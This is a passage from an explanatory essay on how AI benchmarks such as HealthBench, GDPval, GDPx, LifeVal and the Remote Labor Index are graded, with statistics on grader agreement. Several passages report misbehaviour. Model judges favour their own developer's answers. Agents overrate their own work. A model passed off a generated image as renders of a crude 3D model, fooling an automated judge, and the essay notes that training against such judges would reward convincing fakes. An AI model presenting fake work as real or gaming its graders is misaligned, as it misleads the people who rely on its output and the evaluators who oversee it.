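Dev and colleagues also had three people without relevant expertise grade the essays and three others grade the biology answers. Their errors were 16 points on the essays and 19 on the biology, compared with 13 and 12 for GPT-4.1. Grading all 48 biology answers cost $240 per person and about 16 cents for the model. These groups are very small, but the cost difference is large enough to matter even if the model were somewhat less accurate.

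Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria generally made the scores less accurate. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 10 points to 24. This result may not apply to HealthBench, which also marks each criterion separately, because the criteria were produced differently. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, whereas a model split RAND's rubrics and software set the weights using artificial examples. The biology test is a closer comparison because experts wrote its lists of required items. Marking those items one at a time slightly increased GPT-4.1's error but reduced the error of some weaker models.

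Judges can also show self-preference. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models recognise and favour their own writing. This is a concern for HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 marked its own answers, and for HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.4 marked its own answers as well as the physicians'. *JHealthBench-L* sensibly also reports a model's rank under a second judge if the first judge comes from the same developer as the model.

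### Equal agreement and unequal bias

Suppose models X and Y are each scored on 1,000 criteria and truly meet 700 of them. A physician and a model judge mark all the answers, and each misjudges 200 criteria per model.

| | Unmet criteria marked as met | Met criteria marked as unmet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician on X | 100 | 100 | 70% |
| Physician on Y | 100 | 100 | 70% |
| Model judge on X | 150 | 50 | 80% |
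| Model judge on Y | 50 | 150 | 60% |

Both graders are right 80% of the time. The physician correctly gives the models equal scores, but the judge puts X 20 points ahead. Testing on more conversations would make this false lead look more certain.

Physicians have biases too, but when many physicians grade, some of their individual preferences should cancel out. A single model judge applies the same preferences to every answer, and those preferences may differ from human ones. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, by Mathew, Taher and colleagues, found that models tend to give short or underdeveloped essays higher marks than people do.

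Matching human agreement is also a low standard when people often disagree, as HealthBench's physicians did. It would be better to compare the judge with marks that several physicians have agreed on. In *JHealthBench-L*, the two physicians had macro-F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898 against the agreed marks, but only 0.756 against each other. Part of this difference is automatic, because the agreed marks drew on the physicians' own marks. But it suggests that a judge could match the agreement between individual physicians and still be much worse than a careful panel.

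How accurate a judge needs to be depends on how its scores will be used. GPT-4.1 is probably accurate enough to show that a model scoring 50% on HealthBench is better than one scoring 20%. Its agreement with physicians is not enough to show that a two-point lead reflects a real difference, particularly when comparing a model from its own developer with a competitor's. That agreement also doesn't show that dangerous answers are rare, because a judge can miss most of them and still agree with physicians about everything else.

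As with patches on SWE-bench, an evaluator can have people check a random sample for each model. Here, physicians would mark criteria without knowing which model wrote the answers, and the evaluator would subtract their pass rate from the judge's. If the judge and the physicians disagree on about 20% of criteria, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points for a sample of 400 independent criteria. That is easily precise enough to detect the 10-point errors in the example, but checking a two-point lead would take several thousand physician marks for each model.

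## GDPval and comparison by professionals

HealthBench responses earn credit only for meeting criteria that a physician wrote in advance. In GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, professionals instead compare two finished pieces of work, one by an AI model and one by an experienced person in the same occupation. They judge each piece as a whole, so they can consider anything they notice, such as a wrong total or an ugly slide.

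### Tasks and graders

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is named after gross domestic product (GDP). OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected the occupations in each that earn the most in total and are mainly digital. An occupation counted as mainly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks in a US Department of Labor database as digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and private detectives.

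Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request and a deliverable, the finished work the writer produced in response. Requests often come with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 tasks, five per occupation. Half of these would take a professional five hours or less, and the longest would take 100 hours.

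Other professionals from the same occupation grade a model on the public tasks by reviewing the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranking the deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the first round, each model did each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At one hour each, grading a single model would take one person nearly a year of full-time work.

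### The first results and the claim of parity

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models. The best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. The paper's cost analysis uses win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o (spring 2024) and 39.0% for GPT-5 (summer 2025). These models are all more than a year old, so the results are now mainly useful for understanding the method.

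The paper describes the best models of the time as approaching parity with experts, but the definition of parity depends on how an evaluator treats ties. According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. If two people do equally good work and there are no ties, each should win 50% of the time. If graders declare a tie in 10% of comparisons, each should win 45%, and each person's rate of wins plus ties is 55%. When some comparisons are tied, a model with a 50% rate of wins plus ties therefore loses more often than it wins.

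The choice of tasks also adds error. With 220 tasks, the standard error would be 3.4 points if all nine comparisons on a task always came out the same way. In practice they sometimes differ, and averaging them reduces the error to about 2.2 points if the model's chance of winning is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, as in Miller's example. The right figure is probably between the two.

On the more cautious figure, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1 runs from 41% to 54%. That includes 50%, but if 10% of comparisons were ties, parity would require 55%, which is above the interval. The results fit the claim that the model was approaching parity, but would not have supported a claim that it had reached it.

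Patwardhan and colleagues also report win rates by sector and by occupation. Each occupation has only five public tasks, so its win rate has a standard error of between 14 and 22 points on the same assumptions. A model that wins 60% of nurses' tasks and 40% of lawyers' tasks may be equally good at both.

Another difficulty with calling any win rate "human level" is that the human deliverable comes from the person who wrote the task, who knew exactly what the request meant. OpenAI had also accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, so a typical member of the occupation might do worse. Having a second professional do each task would help, because their results against the first would show what a competent human scores on GDPval, without assuming it is 50%.

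### What a loss costs

A win rate does not show how much worse the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought that GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

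These differences matter when someone converts win rates into savings. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) announced that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. That counts only the model's own running time and price. The paper also works out what happens if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result is not good enough:

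expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human's time

GDPval's public tasks take a person 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a deliverable takes 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a person, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. If a professional reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the task whenever the model loses, a win rate of 39% gives an expected time of 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working unaided. With GPT-4o, the same process would be slower than working unaided.

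This estimate is probably too pessimistic about GPT-5, because it assumes that the professional throws away every deliverable that would lose to a human's. Many of those were good enough to use, and others might need only small repairs. But the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the professional misses, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

### What 71% agreement amounts to

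The professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, by the paper's measure. OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time. The grader looks nearly as good as another professional when the difference is described as about five percentage points.

The measure gives a verdict H the value 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable,

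agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Two graders get full credit if they pick the same side, half if one picks a side and the other declares a tie, and none if they pick opposite sides.

Two graders who guessed without looking at the work would still agree fairly often. If they never declared ties and picked each side half the time, they would agree in 50% of cases. If they chose evenly among the three verdicts, three of the nine possible combinations would match, four would get half credit because only one grader declared a tie, and two would get none. Their agreement would be (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 = 55.6%.

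The paper does not correct these figures for chance agreement, but the kappa formula can. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each grader declared a tie or preferred the human's work, so the table shows kappa under three assumptions about those rates.

| Assumed habit | Chance agreement | Two experts | Expert and automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tie, pick each side equally often | 50% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
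| Choose evenly among the three verdicts | 55.6% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Never tie, pick the human 70% of the time | 58% | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The first figure for experts, for example, is (0.708 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42. The last row may be the most realistic, since most of the models usually lost. Under all of these assumptions, professionals agree only modestly with each other. The automated grader achieves only 60% to 75% of the experts' agreement beyond chance, so the five-point difference in raw agreement considerably understates the gap.

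Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and similar statistics are less directly applicable here because the three verdicts have an order. That isn't a strong reason to leave them out, because Cohen published a weighted kappa for ordered categories in 1968. The calculation in the table is a simple version of it.

Even careful professionals can have low agreement, because two good budgets or legal memos can have different strengths, which they may reasonably weigh differently. Averaging reduces the effect of this disagreement on the scores. If kappa is treated as the reliability of a single verdict, which is only roughly right, an expert kappa between 0.34 and 0.42 gives the average of three graders' verdicts a reliability of about 0.6 to 0.7. The average over 220 tasks is steadier still, provided the errors don't favour one side.

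Agreement was highest for the weakest models, because graders could easily tell their work from a professional's. Part of the high agreement is again due to chance. If two graders each preferred GPT-4o's work 12.5% of the time and never declared a tie, they would agree on 78% of cases even if their choices were unrelated. As models approach the human standard, more comparisons are close and agreement should fall. Comparison with a human is therefore least reliable near parity, where people most want to know how the two compare.

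OpenAI does not treat the automated grader as a replacement for experts. The grader agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits the evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed internet access or software in languages other than Python.

### What else moves the win rate

The graders were not told which deliverable came from a model, but they may often have guessed. OpenAI removed the models' names from filenames but did not edit the content. Its own models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Graders who recognised a model's work could have marked it up or down depending on their view of AI, so it is hard to know which way this would shift the results. Asking graders to guess the author after each verdict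 would at least show how often the blinding fails.

Win rates also vary by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate on every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Graders liked Claude's layouts and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. An overall ranking therefore depends on the share of tasks that require each type of file. Suppose model X wins 50% of comparisons on slides and spreadsheets and 30% on plain text, while model Y wins 35% and 45%. If 70% of the tasks require slides or spreadsheets and the rest require plain text, X leads by 44% to 38%. If only 30% require slides or spreadsheets, Y leads by 42% to 36%.

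Some of Claude's advantage could also have come from its scaffold. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's own app to use the app's new file-creation tools, and gave its own models a web search tool and a code interpreter. Both choices are reasonable if the aim is to see each model at its best, but the scores then reflect the products as much as the models.

GPT-5 lost many of its comparisons because of formatting faults, and a better prompt fixed some of them. OpenAI wrote instructions telling the model to turn each page into an image and inspect it before submitting. The instructions eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. They also raised the win rate by 5 points, which is more than the standard error of the whole benchmark. Two evaluators using different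 general-purpose prompts could easily rank the same model differently.

GDPval's most serious limit is that its requests contain so much of the necessary context. A lawyer may have to find out what a client wants before deciding to write a brief. In GDPval, the model is told to write the brief, given the files and often told where to look in them. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its win rates can't be compared with the main results.

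GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, using a company's private software or handling personal information. Its public tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in the government database, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. A company should be cautious about applying the average result on these tasks to a job that is mostly long projects and meetings.

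Developers can also train models for the benchmark. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could do better on GDPval, and it did. The improvement may well carry over to real work, but some of it could come from the model learning what GDPval's graders like.

### GDPval-AA

Few evaluators can pay professionals to make 1,980 comparisons for every new model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, uses the 220 public tasks in a cheaper benchmark called GDPval-AA, in which AI models judge the work by comparing it with other models' work. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 2.1.

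Every model does each task once, in the same scaffold, with up to 250 steps. For each comparison, the software picks one of three models as the judge: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. It shows the judge two models' deliverables for the same task, labelled only A and B in random order, and asks which is better. If a task includes audio or video, the judge is always Gemini. Artificial Analysis fits a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, as Arena does with its public votes, and fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

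Using one scaffold for every model removes a source of unfairness in OpenAI's original test. Using judges from three companies also limits the effect of any one judge's preferences, although the panel includes no judges from the other developers whose models are tested.

But the ratings can't be converted into GDPval win rates, because the comparisons include no human work. A model rated 1700 is 100 points above the anchor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the judges would be expected to prefer its work to the anchor's 64% of the time. Predicting how often they would prefer it to a professional's work would require a rating for the professional's work too.

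| Professional's rating, if there were one | Predicted win rate of the 1700 model against the professional |
|---|---|
| 1500 | 76% |
| 1700 | 50% |
| 1800 | 36% |

All three rows are consistent with the same leaderboard. Artificial Analysis could narrow down which row applies by adding human deliverables to the comparison, but the result would still depend on the model judges' preferences. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with professionals less than professionals agreed with each other, and a different panel of judges would need its own check against professionals to show whether it agrees with them more closely.

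Ratings from different versions may not be comparable. A new anchor is easy to correct for, because it moves every rating by the same amount. New judges are harder to correct for, because they may give more weight to accuracy and less to layout, which would change the gaps between ratings and perhaps their order. To continue the old series, Artificial Analysis would need to have the new judges assess the old deliverables. A rating should therefore appear with its version number and the names of the judges and the anchor.

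Artificial Analysis starts with a balanced set of matches and then favours pairs of models with similar ratings, because those comparisons give more information. This resembles the adaptive pairing that Bramley criticised in school assessment, where chance results in early comparisons could create a lasting apparent difference. The balanced first stage reduces that risk. Running more matches does not increase the number of tasks behind the ratings, which remains 220.

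### GDPx

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, released GDPx on November 2, 2026, as a successor to GDPval. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the firm argues that GDPval predates modern AI agents and gives the model every detail it needs. In one GDPx finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files.

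The benchmark has 206 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo*. They come from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, trading, software and law, and each has an eight-hour time limit. Tasks are scored pass or fail in some fields and with partial credit in others. The overall score averages three attempts and weights each field equally, according to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*.

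Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* lists GDPx scores of 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance. The gap between these scores and the 47.6% from GDPval does not show that AI has become worse at professional work, because GDPval measured how often a model's work was at least as good as a person's, whereas GDPx measures success on much harder tasks against a fixed standard. Knowing how often professionals succeed under the same rules and time limit would help in interpreting the 12%.

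The differences between the top models are small for a test of this size. With 206 pass-or-fail tasks, a score of 12% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Averaging three attempts and comparing the models task by task should both reduce this, but a lead of 1.1 points is still weak evidence. Results for single fields are much weaker evidence. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has about 19, and a model that can do 10% of such tasks would fail all 19 about 14% of the time.

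The choice of fields also affects the ranking. SemiAnalysis believes safety filters, which block some requests about dangerous subjects, lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra comes first, and TecnoAndroid reports that two other models also move ahead of Carbon. SemiAnalysis says this second ranking is closer to its impressions of the models. Both rankings are useful, because a biologist choosing a product needs to know how often it will refuse to help, while someone forecasting what AI can do needs results without the filters.

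Each model ran in its developer's own scaffold where possible, such as Claude Code for Opus 5.5 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra, so these scores again describe combinations of model and software. According to Tamindir, the tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. If one of them had sold similar tasks to a developer, that developer's models would have an advantage the leaderboard doesn't show.

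### LifeVal

On the same day, OpenAI announced LifeVal, which tests how well AI helps with everyday life rather than paid work. OpenAI surveyed 3,995 people about what they most wanted from a personal assistant. About 100 ChatGPT users then wrote tasks, supplied the personal context they would give the model, and wrote rubrics for judging the result, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. They had to show they knew what a right answer looked like. Someone proposing a financial planning task, for example, should have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

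LifeVal partly addresses the complaint about ready-made context, because the model may have to find what it needs in past chats and on websites. The person who wants the help writes the rubric, which is sensible for a task such as choosing a kindergarten, where the right answer depends on the family. However, each rubric reflects one person's priorities and, like HealthBench's rubrics, can miss faults that its author did not foresee.

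GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) lists five of the examples that OpenAI published, with scores from 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes to 100% for finding a new home. All five are well above Astra's average, so they are not typical of the benchmark.

Some of the large rise, about 31 points in less than a year, surely reflects better models. But OpenAI has also used LifeVal over the past year to improve its models on these tasks, so the score may have risen faster than the models' usefulness on errands that LifeVal does not include. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks, the scoring code or the margins of error. An independent group could test it by collecting a few hundred new errands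 from other users and running both models on them.

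## The Remote Labor Index and the test of client acceptance

In GDPval, a model's work can lose to a professional's and still be good enough to use. A client who has ordered a floor plan usually has no other version to compare it with, and just decides whether to accept it. In October 2025, the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which applies this test to AI. Its main score, the automation rate, is the share of freelance projects on which graders think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

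### The projects and the graders

Most of the 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for paying clients. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Every project has a brief, input files and the deliverable that the professional produced. One client wanted a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice-over. The freelancers reported that the projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average. A few very large jobs raise these averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

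The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and anything that graders couldn't view in a web browser. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many such projects and including them would have revealed little. The automation rate is therefore not an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. A model that passed 38 of the existing 240 projects would score 16%. If the index also had 60 writing projects and the model passed 50 of them, its score would be 29%.

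Three graders judge each AI deliverable separately, and the majority decides. They study the brief, the input files and the human deliverable, then give the AI's work a 1, 2 or 3. A 1 means the work falls so far short of the human's that a reasonable client would reject it. A 2 means it satisfies the brief as well as the human's work does and a client would accept it, and a 3 means it is also better overall than the human's. Scores of 2 and 3 count as passes. If the human deliverable has a small flaw, graders should forgive a similar one in the AI's.

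No real client takes part. Mazeika and colleagues tell graders to imagine a reasonable one so that personal taste matters less, but *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that it is unclear how well graders adopt the view of a customer with money at stake. The graders also know which deliverable came from the AI, because they use the human one as the reference, whereas GDPval's graders were not told which was which.

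Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first but gave them up because they found that work could satisfy the items on a rubric and still be unprofessional, especially in design, where quality is hard to put into words. For the ring, a rubric might require the new cut of stone, one picture in rose gold and another in yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, a flaw that would have affected a rubric score only if the rubric had an item about prongs. The Center for AI Safety says that a client would not accept the result.

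Tests on the office work of Epoch AI, a research institute, show a similar gap between rubric scores and acceptable work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric credit on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The October test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

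Holistic judgement is also quick, because a grader can stop at the first fatal flaw. Graders averaged 11.4 minutes per verdict, whereas a GDPval comparison takes over an hour. Such flaws were easy to find in early AI work, where 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files or similar technical faults. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer, and graders to agree less often, as the work improves.

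### What 94.4% agreement amounts to

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the AI's work passed. Since even the best agent's work passed on only 2.5% of projects, much of this agreement could be due to chance. The amount of chance agreement depends on how often an individual grader passes work, which the paper does not report. The table shows three possibilities for 1,000 deliverables, assuming both graders pass the same share.

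| Share each grader passes | Both pass | Only one passes | Both reject | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 0 | 56 | 944 | 94.6% | about 0 |
| 5% | 22 | 56 | 922 | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 72 | 56 | 872 | 82.0% | 0.69 |

All three rows match the published agreement rate of 94.4%. In the first row, the two graders never pass the same piece of work, while in the last they agree on most of the successes.

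If the 94.4% agreement is an average over pairs of graders, then pairs disagreed 5.6% of the time. When three graders split two against one, two of the three pairs disagree, so about 8.4% of deliverables must have had a split vote. The final automation rates of the six agents in the paper average only 1.75%, so most split votes were one acceptance against two rejections, unless later checks overturned many majority verdicts. For every deliverable that the majority accepted, there were four or five that only one grader accepted. On these assumptions, kappa was between 0.14 and 0.36.

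The researchers checked passes much more thoroughly than rejections. They audited every pass, which was feasible because there were so few. To look for good work that graders had wrongly rejected, two researchers examined one deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none. They calculate that the rate of wrongful rejection is at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence. That limit is high relative to the benchmark's top score of 2.5%. If graders had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the work they turned down, the best agent's true score would have been about 8%.

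With so few passes, the automation rate could barely separate the first agents. The researchers therefore also had graders compare pairs of AI deliverables, and fitted Elo ratings with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. Graders could choose either deliverable or call the two equal. Two graders gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and chose opposite sides 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2% of cases, one grader chose a deliverable and the other called the two equal.

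If graders had chosen among the three verdicts at random, with equal probability, they would have matched 33.3% of the time and contradicted each other 22.2% of the time. On that assumption, kappa for exact matches is (0.569 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.35. Giving half credit when only one grader calls a tie, as GDPval does, raises the agreement to 75.5%, slightly above the 70.8% for GDPval's professionals. Graders rarely contradicted each other, so these comparisons are reasonable for ranking agents, but the ratings are a poor guide to acceptance. The commercial agent Manus had a rating of 509, which implies that graders would prefer its work to a professional's 5.6% of the time, more than twice as often as they accepted it.

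### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models, the best of which passed 15.8% of projects. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no margins of error, but readers can calculate them because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which suits small proportions better than the usual formula.

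| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |

The rise from Manus to Fable 5 is far too large to be explained by chance in which projects were chosen. Chance could easily explain the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and most of the original ranking, in which the best and worst of six agents were four projects apart.

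The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* gave the first figure for Fable 5, 16.1%. It covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and would have fallen to 14.6% if the model had failed all the others. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced passable work about a fifth of the time. That would be about 48 projects. It is hard to say how much better these models are than Fable 5 without their names or exact figures.

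The automation rate also gives a $50 job the same weight as one worth thousands. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Assessing the effect on freelancers' income requires the share of value as well as the share of projects.

The models were not the only thing that changed between October and July:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
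| Scaffold | OpenHands or Scale AI's own, except for finished products such as Manus | Claude Code or Codex, with added control of a desktop |
| Software | A basic desktop or command line, with tools for generating images, speech and video | Over 30 professional applications |
| Time limit | 1 hour by default | 24 hours |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Outside review | None | A critic agent that sends work back |

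The critic may matter a great deal. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and rarely examined it critically. The critic, a second agent, therefore opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The loop also gives the agent a way to use more of its budget. In the first round, an average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate and none reached the $30 limit, so raising the limit alone would have changed nothing. The Center says the loop improves results but does not say by how much.

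Brand and Burnham thought the first results probably understated what the models could do, because the models had a one-hour limit and lacked suitable software. But the index's developers told them they had already added software and extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still passed only 3.75% of projects. Those changes evidently didn't raise the pass rate much by themselves.

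The best evidence that the models themselves improved is the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which both ran in Claude Code with the critic. Fable 5 passed 18 more projects, a difference of 7.5 points, with a standard error of about 3 points even without accounting for both models having done the same projects. Fable 5 had three times the budget, although the Center explains this by its higher price per word of output. Running one of the 2025 models in the July set-up would show how much of the overall rise came from the scaffold, tools and critic. The combined figure is useful for forecasting automation, since businesses will also use the best tools available, but it is much less useful for measuring how quickly models are improving.

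### A calibrated judge that stopped working

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its judge, built from a frontier model, opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers calibrated the judge on work by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human graders had passed 3.3% of this work, and the researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until it passed about the same share. They then kept that threshold and used the judge on two models that were not part of the calibration.

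| | Human graders | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates. However, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with both new models well above the older ones, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking.

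Calibration failed because it fixed only the total number of deliverables the judge passed. A judge can pass the right number but the wrong ones if its wrongful passes and wrongful rejections cancel out. If each of the four earlier agents attempted all 240 projects, humans rejected 928 of their 960 deliverables. The judge passed about 32, so even if all of those were mistakes, it wrongly passed no more than 3.4% of the bad work. It passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, of which at most 15 were good, so it wrongly passed at least 28 of the 225 bad ones, or 12%. For Opus 4.8 the figure is at least 11%. The judge was therefore more than three times as likely to pass bad work from these two agents as from the earlier four.

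The most plausible reason is that the newer models' failures look better. An empty file or an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one is easy to reject. GPT-5.5's failure on one architecture project was much harder to spot. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it to discover this. The Center for AI Safety argues that current agents are weakest at operating the software this requires, so a judge built from one shares the weaknesses of the agents it grades.

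The experiment gives strong reason to be wary of trends measured by model judges. Evaluators often keep the same judge from year to year so that scores remain comparable. Here the judge and its threshold stayed the same, but its error rate changed with the work it was judging. Its scores alone would have shown acceptance rising nearly sixfold between the earlier agents and Opus 4.8, whereas human graders found a 2.5-fold rise. Training models against such a judge would probably make the problem worse, because a convincing fake would earn the same reward as real work.

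Model judges still seem adequate for ranking systems whose performance is far apart. To estimate an absolute rate with less human checking, evaluators could have people check everything the judge passes and a random sample of what it rejects. For GPT-5.5, this would mean checking 43 passes and a sample of the other 197 deliverables. The sample would have to be large, because if people checked 50 rejected deliverables and found no successes, there could still be as many as nine among the other 147, which is a lot when the true total is around 15.

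### Why GDPval's scores are so much higher

In February 2026 Brand and Burnham compared the index with GDPval:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Real freelance projects | Tasks that experts devised |
| Typical work | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Research and writing |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Interaction with the client | None | None |
| Best score at the time | 4% | 74% wins or ties |

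The contrast is just as large for a single model. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, but passed 2.5% of the freelance projects at a medium setting. These results can both be right, though Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* presented the two benchmarks as a disagreement between OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety about how much remote work AI can automate. The brief also noted how much the content of the tasks matters.

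The standard of judgement probably isn't the main cause, since both scores count work that is as good as the human's or better. The index's standard may be more lenient about near misses. A GDPval deliverable that is slightly worse than the professional's loses, whereas a grader for the index should fail work only if a client would reject it. But the index's graders may be stricter because they know which work is the AI's and their training covers common AI faults. Evaluators could settle this by having one group of graders apply both standards to the same deliverables.

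Interaction doesn't explain the gap either, because in both tests the model gets one complete set of instructions and submits one result. Brand and Burnham consider this setup more realistic for freelance projects, which come with little background, than for office jobs. Even so, a real client who likes most of a floor plan would usually ask for changes before rejecting it. An AI that responded well to such requests might satisfy more clients than its automation rate implies.

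The choice of tasks is therefore the most likely explanation. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, and the index excludes much of this work by design. Its projects require models to judge how something looks, sounds or moves, and to use specialised software. The available tools add to the difficulty, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux desktop that the agents use, so they have to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD.

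Brand and Burnham also thought the low scores were unsurprising because the freelance projects take people so much longer. The July results make this explanation less convincing. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, the models' success rates were no lower on longer projects, and if anything slightly higher. The models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing recorded music, but they finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes when a person would have needed hours.

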